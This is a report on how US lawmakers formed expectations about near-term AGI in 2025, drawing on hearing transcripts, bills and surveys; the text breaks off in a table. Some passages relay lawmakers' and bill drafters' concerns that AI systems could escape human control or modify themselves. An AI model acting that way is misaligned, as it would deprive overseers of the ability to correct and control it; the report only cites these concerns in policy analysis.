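# Where members of Congress got their near-term AGI expectations in 2025

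## What counts as a near-term AGI expectation, and how can its source be traced?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In 2025 a minority of US senators and representatives began to speak of it as a few years away. They could have picked up that expectation from the heads of AI companies, former employees of those companies, published scenarios, advocacy groups and think tanks, or measurements of how fast AI was improving. To identify the source, we need to define a few loose terms and set rules for what counts as evidence that an idea came from one source rather than another.

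### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In AI jargon, a timeline is a belief about when a given level of AI will arrive, so a person with "short timelines" expects it soon. A near-term expectation is a belief that AGI or superintelligence is a few years away rather than a few decades.

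Speakers mean different things by AGI. *AGI*, a 2025 brief from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists some of the definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", so by that measure a weak form of AGI already existed. Others would count a system as AGI once it had earned $100 billion in profits.

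Members of Congress ran into the same difficulty when they drafted bills. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed an AGI steering committee for the Defense Department in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." Two months later Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It used almost the same threshold, matching or exceeding human performance "across most domains or tasks", to define *superintelligence*. It also required that the system work autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Even with these conditions, "superintelligence by 2030" would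 be a much milder forecast under the bill's definition than in ordinary usage. In December Congress passed a law creating a committee similar to the one Rounds had proposed, under a different name. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it.

A change in definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, a think tank, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later. A layperson could easily take those for the same event. If one senator's briefer said "experts expect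 it in the 2040s" and another's said "not for ninety years", both could have been describing this survey accurately.

Neither figure is near-term, so any members who came to expect AGI within a few years probably didn't get that from the median academic. Sarma and colleagues note that some people, including leaders of the top AI companies, forecast AGI in one to four years.

The same report separates three stages that speakers tend to confuse: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. So nobody can check a date from a member of Congress without knowing which level of AI and which stage it refers to.

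Some people would drop the term "AGI" altogether. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, objected that the term "lacks a clear definition" and called it an arbitrary basis for policy. Dropping it may well be good advice for someone writing a law, but the lack of a clear definition matters less for tracing an idea. A speaker's odd definition can even help, since it may match the definition of whoever briefed the speaker. Definitions also don't explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing.

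### How a forecast reaches a member

Members of Congress hear about technology from many sources. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, an older study from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on the views of more than 140 people in and around Congress. The sources it describes include personal and committee staff, the Congressional Research Service (Congress's in-house research arm), executive agencies, think tanks, universities, lobbyists, and fellows on temporary placements. Some of these sources leave far more written material for outsiders to read than others.

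Hearings leave the most evidence of where an expectation came from. Invited witnesses submit written testimony in advance and summarize it aloud. In the House, each committee member then gets five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. A committee can vote to close a hearing, but the vast majority are open. Most House committees also post hearing documents online, and the printed record can include witnesses' later answers to written questions and letters from people who never appeared, according to the Service's *House Committee Hearings*. For example, anyone could look up the exact words of the forecast that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave to a House committee on June 25, 2025.

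Committees choose their witnesses, however. Christopher M. Davis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that a committee may arrange testimony so that it "communicates the intent of the committee." A chair who already believes that AGI is close can invite a witness who will say so, in which case the belief led to the testimony.

Forecasts also change when members of Congress repeat them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) reviewed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found senators repeating industry witnesses' claims without the original hedges. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had testified that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing in the series, Senator Blumenthal gave curing cancer as an example of "enormously productive uses." Leach is openly critical of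 the industry and picked her passages to illustrate a theme, so they show that hedges get lost but not how often. She also quotes Blumenthal saying in the same hearings that superhuman AI was perhaps only "a couple of years away," so at least one senator had encountered short timelines before 2025.

Private meetings leave much less evidence. In 2024, the Associated Press story *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, carried by ABC News, described AI lobbyists working through slides and briefing papers with members and aides. It counted 462 organizations lobbying on AI that year. The top lobbyist of a software trade group called educating members "the primary thing that we do." Groups worried about AI risk use the same method. The head of government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the AP that offering to answer technical questions, with no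 request attached, was "incredibly powerful." Disclosure filings show some of the spending on lobbying, but not whether a briefing gave a year for AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Travel can be partly traced. The same article describes a network for senior policymakers that offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The House Committee on Ethics requires House travelers to keep their request forms and supporting papers for three further Congresses, so a trip covered by its rules leaves a written record, but the conversations on the trip and the dinners do not.

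Congressional staff probably matter more than the record can show. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional aides, told Transformer that people on the Hill come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. An aide in that position has wide latitude over what the boss reads. Congressional fellows are specialists placed temporarily, often through an outside program such as TechCongress or the Horizon Fellowship. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, spent 2023 and 2024 in the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) lists her work as analyzing bills, training colleagues, and meeting with constituents, companies and federal agencies "to capture their priorities and concerns." Memos from such work normally stay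 internal, and a senator who picks up an AGI date from one may not know who first proposed it.

News stories, books and newsletters pose the opposite problem, because anyone can read the text but nobody outside the office knows whether the member did unless the member mentions it. The same is true of material that groups send to every office. On January 13, 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, issued a two-page guide to AI for the new Congress. The guide defines AGI and names the companies pursuing it but does not forecast when they will succeed, so an aide who read it would have learned nothing about timelines.

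### Two scales

Two questions run through everything that follows, so each gets a scale. How definite was the member about timing?

- **Own date:** the member ties a level of AI to a year, a range of years or a countable period ("within three years") and speaks on his or her own account.
- **Attributed date:** the member repeats such a date as someone else's.
- **Undated claim of nearness:** AGI is "soon" or "coming", with no year or period.
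- **No timing:** the member discusses AGI, perhaps with great alarm, and gives no hint of when.

And how good is the evidence for where the expectation came from?

- **Named source:** the member credits a person, a text or a dataset.
- **Exposure:** a record shows that the member heard or received a forecast, without evidence that the member adopted it.
- **Inference from similar wording:** the member's language resembles an earlier text, and nothing else connects them.

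Suppose a senator tells a hearing, "The head of one of these labs sat in that chair in May and told us AGI by 2028. I don't know if he's right. But it's coming, and it's coming soon." The first sentence attributes a date to someone whose name will be in the May transcript. The last is the senator's own claim that AGI is near, with no date. Reporting this as "senator predicts AGI by 2028" would be wrong, because the senator expressly declined to endorse that date.

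Small changes to the senator's statement would change how it is classified. If the senator had said only "AGI will be here by 2028", the statement would count as an own date. The May attendance list would then show exposure, and the matching year would make the executive a likely but unproven source. If the senator had given no date and warned of "a country of geniuses in a data center", the phrase would suggest Anthropic as the source, because its chief executive made it popular. That would be inference from wording, the weakest grade, because by 2025 a speechwriter could have found the phrase almost anywhere.

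The source a member names is the best available evidence of where an expectation came from, but it isn't proof. Politicians choose whom to credit, and they may name a famous scientist rather than a lobbyist because it sounds better in a speech.

### What the public record can't settle

What members say publicly about AGI may differ from what they believe. One member may talk up AGI to win money for a program or to embarrass a company, while another may expect it within three years and never mention it because no voter has asked. "No timing" therefore describes a statement and doesn't imply that the speaker is a skeptic.

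The words may not be the member's own, either. Staff have ghostwritten speeches for almost as long as Congress has existed, and some now use chatbots for part of the work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides, describes offices using AI for speeches and hearing questions. One Republican aide said his subcommittee had also used it to suggest witnesses. This makes wording even weaker evidence of where an idea came from, since two offices that ask the same chatbot the same question could get the same phrase without sharing a human source. Practice varies by office, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, recently barred her staff from generating floor speeches with AI. These accounts date from 2026, so it is unclear how far they apply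 to speeches from early 2025.

The gaps also bias the evidence toward witnesses, because hearings leave a written record and most briefings don't. Any count of traceable sources will underrepresent lobbyists, aides and dinner companions, and will make an executive who testified once look more influential than one who visited forty offices.

### Early 2025

The 119th Congress met in January 2025 with Republicans in control of both chambers and little appetite for regulating AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that June that no broad federal law on the technology existed. China dominated the discussion. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had delivered its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation was a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop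 AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. By February the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how advanced China's models were, and the commissioners were presenting their report to lawmakers. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that America had to get there first. He offered no date, and his argument doesn't depend on one. By June the biggest fight was over a provision in the budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years or cost them federal broadband money. Tech industry groups lobbied for it, and Hawley and two other Republican senators reportedly asked their leader to remove it, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The Senate stripped the provision on July 1. While the fight lasted, members on both sides had a practical reason to talk about where AI was heading, and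 AI companies and their critics had a reason to tell them.

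## How often did members of Congress put a date on AGI in 2025?

Members of Congress hardly ever put a date on AGI in 2025. In two House hearings on AI, one in June and one in September, 19 members spoke, one of them at both. None gave their own date for AGI, though two repeated dates they credited to other people. One said AI would "soon" be able to do its own research but didn't give a year. The rest either talked about AGI without hinting when it might arrive or didn't mention it.

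Both hearings gave members a good opportunity to put a date on AGI. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the first on June 25 (transcript in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Its official subject was competition with China, but much of the discussion was about AI escaping human control. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." Transformer wrote that week that lawmakers had shown awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago." A House Oversight subcommittee held the second hearing, on the future of AI, on September 17 (transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). The chair brought up AGI in her opening statement.

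### The tally

Each member who spoke has one entry per hearing, based on their most definite statement about when AGI or superintelligence would arrive. Members who discussed either one without saying when it would arrive are graded "no timing", and those who mentioned neither are in a separate row.

| Most definite statement | June 25, China committee | September 17, Oversight subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
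| Own date | 0 | 0 |
| Attributed date | 0 | 2 (Mace, McGuire) |
| Undated claim of nearness | 1 (Moran) | 0 |
| No timing | 4 (Dunn, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Torres) | 1 (Burlison) |
| Mentioned neither | 9 (Brown, Carson, Hinson, Johnson, Khanna, LaHood, Moolenaar, Moulton, Nunn) | 3 (Brown, Crane, Subramanyam) |
| Members who spoke | 14 | 6 |

In June, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said the most about AGI. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and described the machines in it as a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He warned that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI," but never said when anyone might build AGI.

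Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted the consequences of superintelligence without giving a year for its arrival. He described a race for it between the United States and China, and said the first country to get there would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century." This implies only that superintelligence will arrive sometime this century.

The other two treated AGI as a serious prospect in their questions. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a government's loss of control could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor." Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world."

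### Dates that nobody asked for

The dates in the June transcript came from a witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic. He told the committee that "powerful AI", his company's preferred term, might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. A second witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said only that superintelligence could come "in the next several years." Clark returned to the subject in his answers to four members, none of whom had asked when powerful AI would arrive. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, had asked about a middle ground on the proposed ban on state AI laws. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, had raised the same ban. Tokuda had asked whether AI companies should invest directly in the infrastructure they rely on. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked how soon the government needed agreed safety tests, and Clark worked backward from his date for powerful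 AI to answer.

None of the four members disputed or adopted Clark's date. LaHood thanked Clark and yielded back. Moulton said he hoped the answer would "inform our colleagues' votes" on the budget bill that contained the ban, which used the urgency of the answer without addressing the date. Tokuda agreed that the demand for resources would be great, then turned to superintelligence. Khanna moved on to unemployment among young graduates. These responses are hard to interpret because each member had only five minutes, and someone who believed Clark could have responded the same way as someone who thought he was selling something. The hearing counts as exposure in this report because 14 members took part and an AI executive gave a date, but nothing the members said shows that they adopted it.

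### Moran's "soon"

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to making his own forecast. He told the witnesses he had been learning how AI works "behind the scenes" and explained that programmers no longer write every rule a system follows, because the system effectively writes its own. He said it was his understanding that "AI systems will soon have the capability to conduct its own research and development" and that they would solve problems in ways people sometimes couldn't control. He asked how the United States could harness this while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same.

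That is an undated claim of nearness. "Soon" could mean eighteen months or ten years, and no later event could prove Moran wrong.

Moran was talking about automated AI research and development, which isn't quite AGI, either. It means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, and a system might do that while still failing at much other intellectual work. Beall connected the two in his reply. He called an "AGI-level system" that could build its own successors "the very clear red line in which the danger starts," and Moran said he absolutely agreed. A stricter count would still exclude Moran, which would leave the June column with no claims that AGI was near.

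Moran said "It is my understanding", which suggests that he had heard or read the idea somewhere, but he named no source. None of the witnesses had mentioned automated research aloud before he did, so he probably arrived with the idea, whether from written testimony, a staff memo or his own reading. Undated claims like "soon" are generally harder to trace, because people can repeat them without naming a source. Speakers who borrow a date often name its source because they want someone else to answer for it.

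### September

In the September subcommittee, by contrast, members asked witnesses for dates. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, began by saying that some experts thought "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" was just a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, if possible at all. During questions she cited Elon Musk's date and asked Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation how quickly he expected it. After he answered, she mentioned another forecast, from unnamed people in the tech industry. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, credited a date to Hammond and asked the other two witnesses for theirs, but neither would name a year.

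Mace and McGuire both count as attributing dates, since neither endorsed one. Mace did go on to ask Hammond about his biggest concern "when we do get there", which suggests she expected the milestone to arrive eventually, but she didn't say how soon.

Most of these dates were for the "singularity", which may not mean the same thing as AGI. When Mace asked Hammond to define the word, he said it could mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the moment when AIs can build their own successors. Mace had used "singularity" and AGI interchangeably, so it seems fair to count her. McGuire is a weaker case, and dropping him would leave one attributed date in the two hearings combined.

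Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is another debatable case. He read out a passage in which the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Neither the passage nor Burlison gave a date, but Burlison then asked about AI self-improvement "that is occurring", as though it had already begun. Someone could count that as a claim that AGI is near and move him up a row. The first row stays at zero however these disputed cases are classified.

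Searching the transcripts for year numbers would have given a misleading result, because some of the dates members mentioned were not for AGI. Tokuda mentioned 2030 as China's target for leading the world in AI. McGuire used the same year in a question about how many acres of solar panels AI would need. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said chief executives had forecast that AI would take 30 percent of the workforce by 2045. He also said an AI "titan," whom he didn't name, had forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within one to five years. That second forecast comes close to being an AGI date, because an AI that could do half of all entry-level office work would have to be very capable. But it is a forecast about jobs, and companies can cut jobs with systems that fall well short of AGI.

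The two hearings in this tally are a small part of what members said during the year, and they included no senators. The tally leaves out the full Oversight Committee's June 5 hearing on AI in government, where 44 members were present, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If one member gave their own date for AGI there or elsewhere, the count would rise from zero to one. The tally also can't give a rate for Congress as a whole, because both hearings drew members interested in the subject, which, if anything, should have made dates more common than usual.

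In the 2023 and 2024 hearings that Leach reviewed, Senator Blumenthal said superhuman AI was perhaps only "a couple of years away". That is closer to a member giving their own date than anything in either of the later transcripts.

### A survey of every member

The widest search for what members have said about AGI is zroe1's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a one-person project with a budget of a few hundred dollars, posted on the online forum LessWrong on January 16, 2026. It covers every sitting senator and representative. zroe1 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with web search to look up each member's public statements on AI. zroe1 then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score how "AGI-pilled" each member was (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how worried they were about a threat to humanity's survival, and how focused they were on competition with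 China, and plotted the scores against a standard measure of each member's political ideology.

Claude found no substantial quotes on AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post names 21 members, about 4 percent, as AGI-pilled: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The author saw no partisan pattern in the AGI scores generally, but the members most worried about human survival leaned Democratic. The most conservative members were the most likely to care only about China.

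The post quotes 20 of the 21 and cites a 2023 podcast appearance for the other, Representative Dan Crenshaw of Texas. None of the quotations gives a year for AGI, though two come somewhat close. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, compared AI so far to the steam engine and said it would become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality." This is his own prediction and gives a rough period, but the level of AI it describes is too vague to check. Representative Brad Sherman, also a California Democrat, expected to see new species more intelligent than people "in our lifetime." He was clear about the level of intelligence, but his period could mean several decades. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, by contrast, suggested that AGI might be the finish line of the race with China but said the line was "far less clear" than a moon landing.

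So the survey is consistent with the hearings, though it is weaker evidence than its coverage suggests. Being AGI-pilled doesn't depend on timing, so a member who expected AGI in 2060 and worried deeply about it could score as high as one who expected it in 2027. The bar for the list also looks low. Only four of the 21 members use the term AGI or superintelligence, or an abbreviation of either, in the words the post quotes, and one of those, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, was describing people in the industry who say AGI is far off. The entry for Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky rests on a comparison between winning at AI and the dollar's role as reserve currency. The list also omits Torres, who had told a committee that the race for superintelligence would decide the century.

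Not all the statements are from 2025 (Crenshaw's podcast isn't), so 21 may be too high for that year. There are also only one or two quotations per member, so other members may have given a date in something that wasn't quoted.

The author was open about most of this, calling the exercise "inherently subjective and noisy" and admitting that AI wrote much of the code. The author also checked every quotation in the post and found at least one minor mistake in the wider data. In the comments on *What Washington Says About AGI*, one reader asked how the scores had been calibrated, since language models are poor at placing things on a numerical scale. The author replied that the script averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If GPT-4o put a 60 percent chance on a score of 90 and a 40 percent chance on 30, for example, the script would record 66. This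 makes the scores steadier, but it can't correct a model that misunderstands the question. Another reader suggested having separate copies of the model verify the findings, and the author agreed that this would help.

A reader who had recently started working in politics advised comparing members' words with their votes, because a member can voice concern about an issue and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

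A reader and the author also argued about a chart in which moderates seemed less worried about human extinction than members at either political extreme. The reader pointed out that most politicians aren't moderates and most aren't worried, so the few worried ones would stand out at the extremes even if ideology made no difference. The author still suspected the pattern was real but conceded there wasn't strong evidence for it.

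For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter at the Washington news site NOTUS did something similar by hand. The reporter found enough material to sort 256 members, fewer than half of Congress, by whether they felt positive, negative or mixed about AI. Unlike zroe1, the reporter also emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements, and the reporter changed some labels as a result. The labels were strikingly partisan. This is compatible with the even split in zroe1's list, because members can expect AGI soon whether or not they like AI.

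We also found no floor speech, op-ed, interview or social media post from 2025 in which a member gave their own date for AGI. This is weaker evidence than the hearing transcripts, because nobody can check everything 535 politicians said in a year, whereas a hearing can be read in full.

### Dates in bills

Three congressional measures from 2025 deal with AGI or superintelligence by name, but none forecasts when either will arrive.

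Hawley and Blumenthal came nearest to giving a date in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The U.S. Senate text has Congress declare that a federal testing program is necessary "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains," but does not say when AI will reach that level. Under the program, the Energy Department would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise."

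The periods of time in the bill are deadlines for officials. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program and 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which it would then update every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry dates are common in legislation, and a senator who thought superintelligence was forty years off could have picked the same one, so the seven-year limit doesn't show that the sponsors expected it by the early 2030s.

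Krishnamoorthi gave no timing for AGI when he described his AGI Safety Act at the June hearing. He said he was "working on" a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He also said that no AGI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it is safe", a condition that would apply in any year. He had still not introduced the bill when a LessWrong user posted *You Get to Help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, which asked other readers to help with it.

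Of the three, only Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law, on December 18, 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senator Rounds's July bill, in the U.S. Senate text, would have had a similar committee analyze the "current trajectory" of the technologies that could lead to AGI. The final version, which AGORA reproduces, requires the committee to analyze their "forecasted trajectory" "across multiple time horizons", but gives no forecast itself.

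Others described the section in slightly firmer terms than its drafters had. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the committee would analyze AGI "trajectories and timelines." The section refers to "time horizons" rather than "timelines," though the paraphrase is reasonable. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), a December report on the compromise text, used IBM's definition of AGI, which requires a machine to match or exceed people "across any task." This is a stricter test than the one in Rounds's bill.

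The law gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to create the committee and until January 31, 2027 to report to Congress. Clark had told the House that powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, about when the report is due. The bill Rounds introduced five weeks after Clark testified already included both deadlines. But Rounds sits in the Senate and wasn't at that hearing, and nothing in the bill suggests that he had Clark's date in mind. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report, so the public will be able to see whether it gives a year.

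## What did company executives tell Congress directly?

The executives who testified in 2025 gave Congress dates that were years apart. In April, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said some people expected human-level AI in three to four years. In June, Jack Clark of Anthropic said it might be possible to build something apparently more capable within about 18 months. Members mostly took up the two men's points about China and electricity rather than their dates. This was true even of the committee chairman who credited Schmidt with giving him "a sense of mission". His statement is the clearest documented case of one source influencing a member.

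### Schmidt's dates

On April 9 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on how to power AI. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt testified, as did Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies data to companies that build AI models. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan group he founded in 2021 to work on American competitiveness in AI.

Schmidt called the AI revolution "underhyped" in the transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He said the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students in the next year. Human-level intelligence would follow, and "some people think it is within 3 to 4 years." Superintelligence, meaning intelligence higher than that of humans, would come after that, and "we believe, as an industry, that this could occur within a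 decade." Counted from the hearing, those estimates put human-level AI in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2035.

Eric Schmidt endorsed these forecasts to different degrees. He stated the one about mathematicians as fact. He attributed the three-to-four-year forecast to unnamed people and didn't say whether he agreed, so it would be inaccurate to report that he expected human-level AI by 2029. He presented the ten-year forecast as the industry's view and said only that it "could" happen.

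Speaking for himself, Schmidt was more certain that superintelligence would arrive than of when it would. "All of us will be alive when this occurs," he told the committee's chairman. For the committee's younger members, that could mean the 2060s. He also changed his definition, first describing superintelligence as anything above human intelligence, then later that morning describing an AI partner "smarter than the collection of those people." An AI could meet the first definition years before the second.

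Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, had been reading about Oppenheimer, whose goal was a bomb, and he asked Wang, "What is our goal in AI?" Wang answered that AI could help the economy, speed up science and serve as a weapon, but he didn't say what it would mean to win the AI race. Schmidt was more definite, predicting that in five to ten years every American would have "the equivalent of an Einstein" on their phone. He then asked what would happen if that Einstein were Chinese.

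That is probably the closest Schmidt came to giving his own date for AGI. It falls between 2030 and 2035, later than the date he had credited to other people. The two dates may still be consistent, because an Einstein in every pocket would arrive some time after the first one in a laboratory. Bentz didn't ask about the difference and turned to how teachers should prepare.

Wang's opening statement mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. He compared the United States with China on three inputs to AI, telling members that the country was ahead in computing power, roughly level in algorithms and behind in data. His main requests, a national reserve of government data for AI and a single federal standard, would make sense no matter when AGI arrived. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked what would happen if China won, Wang said AI would "very soon" be able to conduct cyberattacks.

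Schmidt told Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, that the lead might matter more than the timing. A six-month lead sounds small, he said, but if progress is nearly vertical, the country behind will find it almost impossible to catch up. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to hurry, whether superintelligence is five years away or fifteen.

He was much more specific about electricity. He said data centers would probably need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, and that an average American nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. He also said many people expected the industry's share of the country's power to go from 3 percent to 99 percent, presumably meaning 9 percent. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, asked him to repeat his comparison with nuclear plants. Bentz and Weber both asked him about very capable AI, but neither mentioned the three-to-four-year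 timeline.

### Guthrie's "sense of mission"

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, began by explaining that the hearing grew out of a talk Schmidt had given at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, the book he wrote with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Guthrie said he left thinking that all of Congress should hear it. He told Schmidt that the talk and the book "gave me a sense of mission" and a direction he wanted to take the committee in for as long as he was chairman.

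Schmidt's influence on Guthrie therefore began before the hearing and led to it. Someone who had only the witness list might conclude that Guthrie first heard the argument when Schmidt testified in April. Guthrie said on the record who persuaded him and where, which chairmen rarely do.

Guthrie summed up Schmidt's message as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI." He said winning was as important as the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency, the comparison that put him on the LessWrong survey's list of "AGI-pilled" members. Crediting Schmidt, he also repeated that Europe had chosen not to grow, that the U.S. needed every source of energy, and that AI would then help deal with climate change. None of these remarks gave a date for AGI, and Guthrie's opening statement didn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

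Guthrie did cite one timeframe from Schmidt. During questions, he held up a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Schmidt argued that technological advances in the next five to ten years would decide which country gained the upper hand. Guthrie asked what that meant militarily, and Schmidt talked about intelligent swarms of drones around Taiwan and cyberattacks that nobody could foresee. The timeframe referred to gaining an advantage over China rather than reaching any level of AI.

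Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, had also read the book and had talked briefly with Schmidt at a dinner at the Library of Congress. He came to much the same conclusion as Guthrie, saying that the country was in an arms race with China over AI and quantum computing and that China would be "the superpower" if it won. He then talked about refining rare earths and building small nuclear reactors. Neither he nor Guthrie mentioned a date, and with only two readers it's hard to say why. Schmidt may not have dwelt on one at the dinner, or they may have had no use for it.

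Guthrie was probably sincere in crediting Schmidt with influencing him. He called the full committee together for a subject that would normally go to a subcommittee, let Schmidt criticize cuts to research funding and obstacles to skilled immigration for much of the day, and said near the end that he had invited him to "tell us what we need to hear." But chairmen praise their witnesses, and energy was already his committee's business, so he may have picked out the parts of Schmidt's message that suited it. Guthrie also said he had heard from "people in this space" that the country had the brainpower and the capital for AI but needed energy and the right regulation, so Schmidt wasn't his only source for that view.

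The testimony seems to have confirmed what Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, already believed. She agreed with Schmidt that AI was developing faster than government could adapt, but said she had reached that conclusion in 2018 after hearing a conference speaker, whom she didn't name. Had she not mentioned the conference, Schmidt would have looked like the source in the transcript.

### Altman's decade

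On May 8, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The hearing was an obvious place to look for a predicted AGI date, since OpenAI's charter commits it to building AGI and 22 senators attended.

Altman began by saying that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that some scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he then said that AI would be "at least as big as the internet, maybe bigger" and that the next decade would be about "abundant intelligence and abundant energy." In these opening remarks, he neither defined AGI nor said when it would arrive. He gave a timeframe for "abundant intelligence" but didn't specify a level of ability, so the prediction might be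 satisfied by widespread, cheap chatbots, which nearly existed when he spoke.

The chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, also compared AI to the internet before Altman did. He opened the hearing by saying that AI might be as transformative as the internet "or even more so," and used the comparison to argue for the light regulation of the 1990s. Altman praised what Cruz had said about innovation and then made the comparison himself. Their agreement at the hearing is therefore not evidence that Cruz got his view of AI's future from Altman.

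The only future year Cruz gave for AI in his opening statement was 2030, China's target for leading the world in it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, talked about chips, electricity and technical standards. Neither used the term AGI. In his opening remarks, where he could choose his subject, Altman began with ChatGPT's users and then asked for more data centers, chips and power. He may have given a date later, since senators questioned him at length and nine of them sent him further questions in writing.

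### Clark's dates

Clark did give a date. In his opening statement to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, he said that by "powerful AI" he meant systems well beyond those of the day, and that it was useful to think of it as "a country of geniuses in a data center." "Geniuses" implies that each system would be more capable than nearly all people, and "country" implies that a very large number would work at once. The phrase doesn't specify which tasks the systems could do or how anyone would check.

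Clark's threshold appears higher than Schmidt's human-level intelligence, but Clark's date was earlier by a year or more. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who sits on both House committees, was the only member present at both hearings. He didn't ask Clark or Schmidt about timing.

His wording changed over the course of the hearing.

| Said to | What Clark said would happen | When | Date that implies |
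|---|---|---|---|
| Whole committee | Powerful AI "could be buildable" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same |
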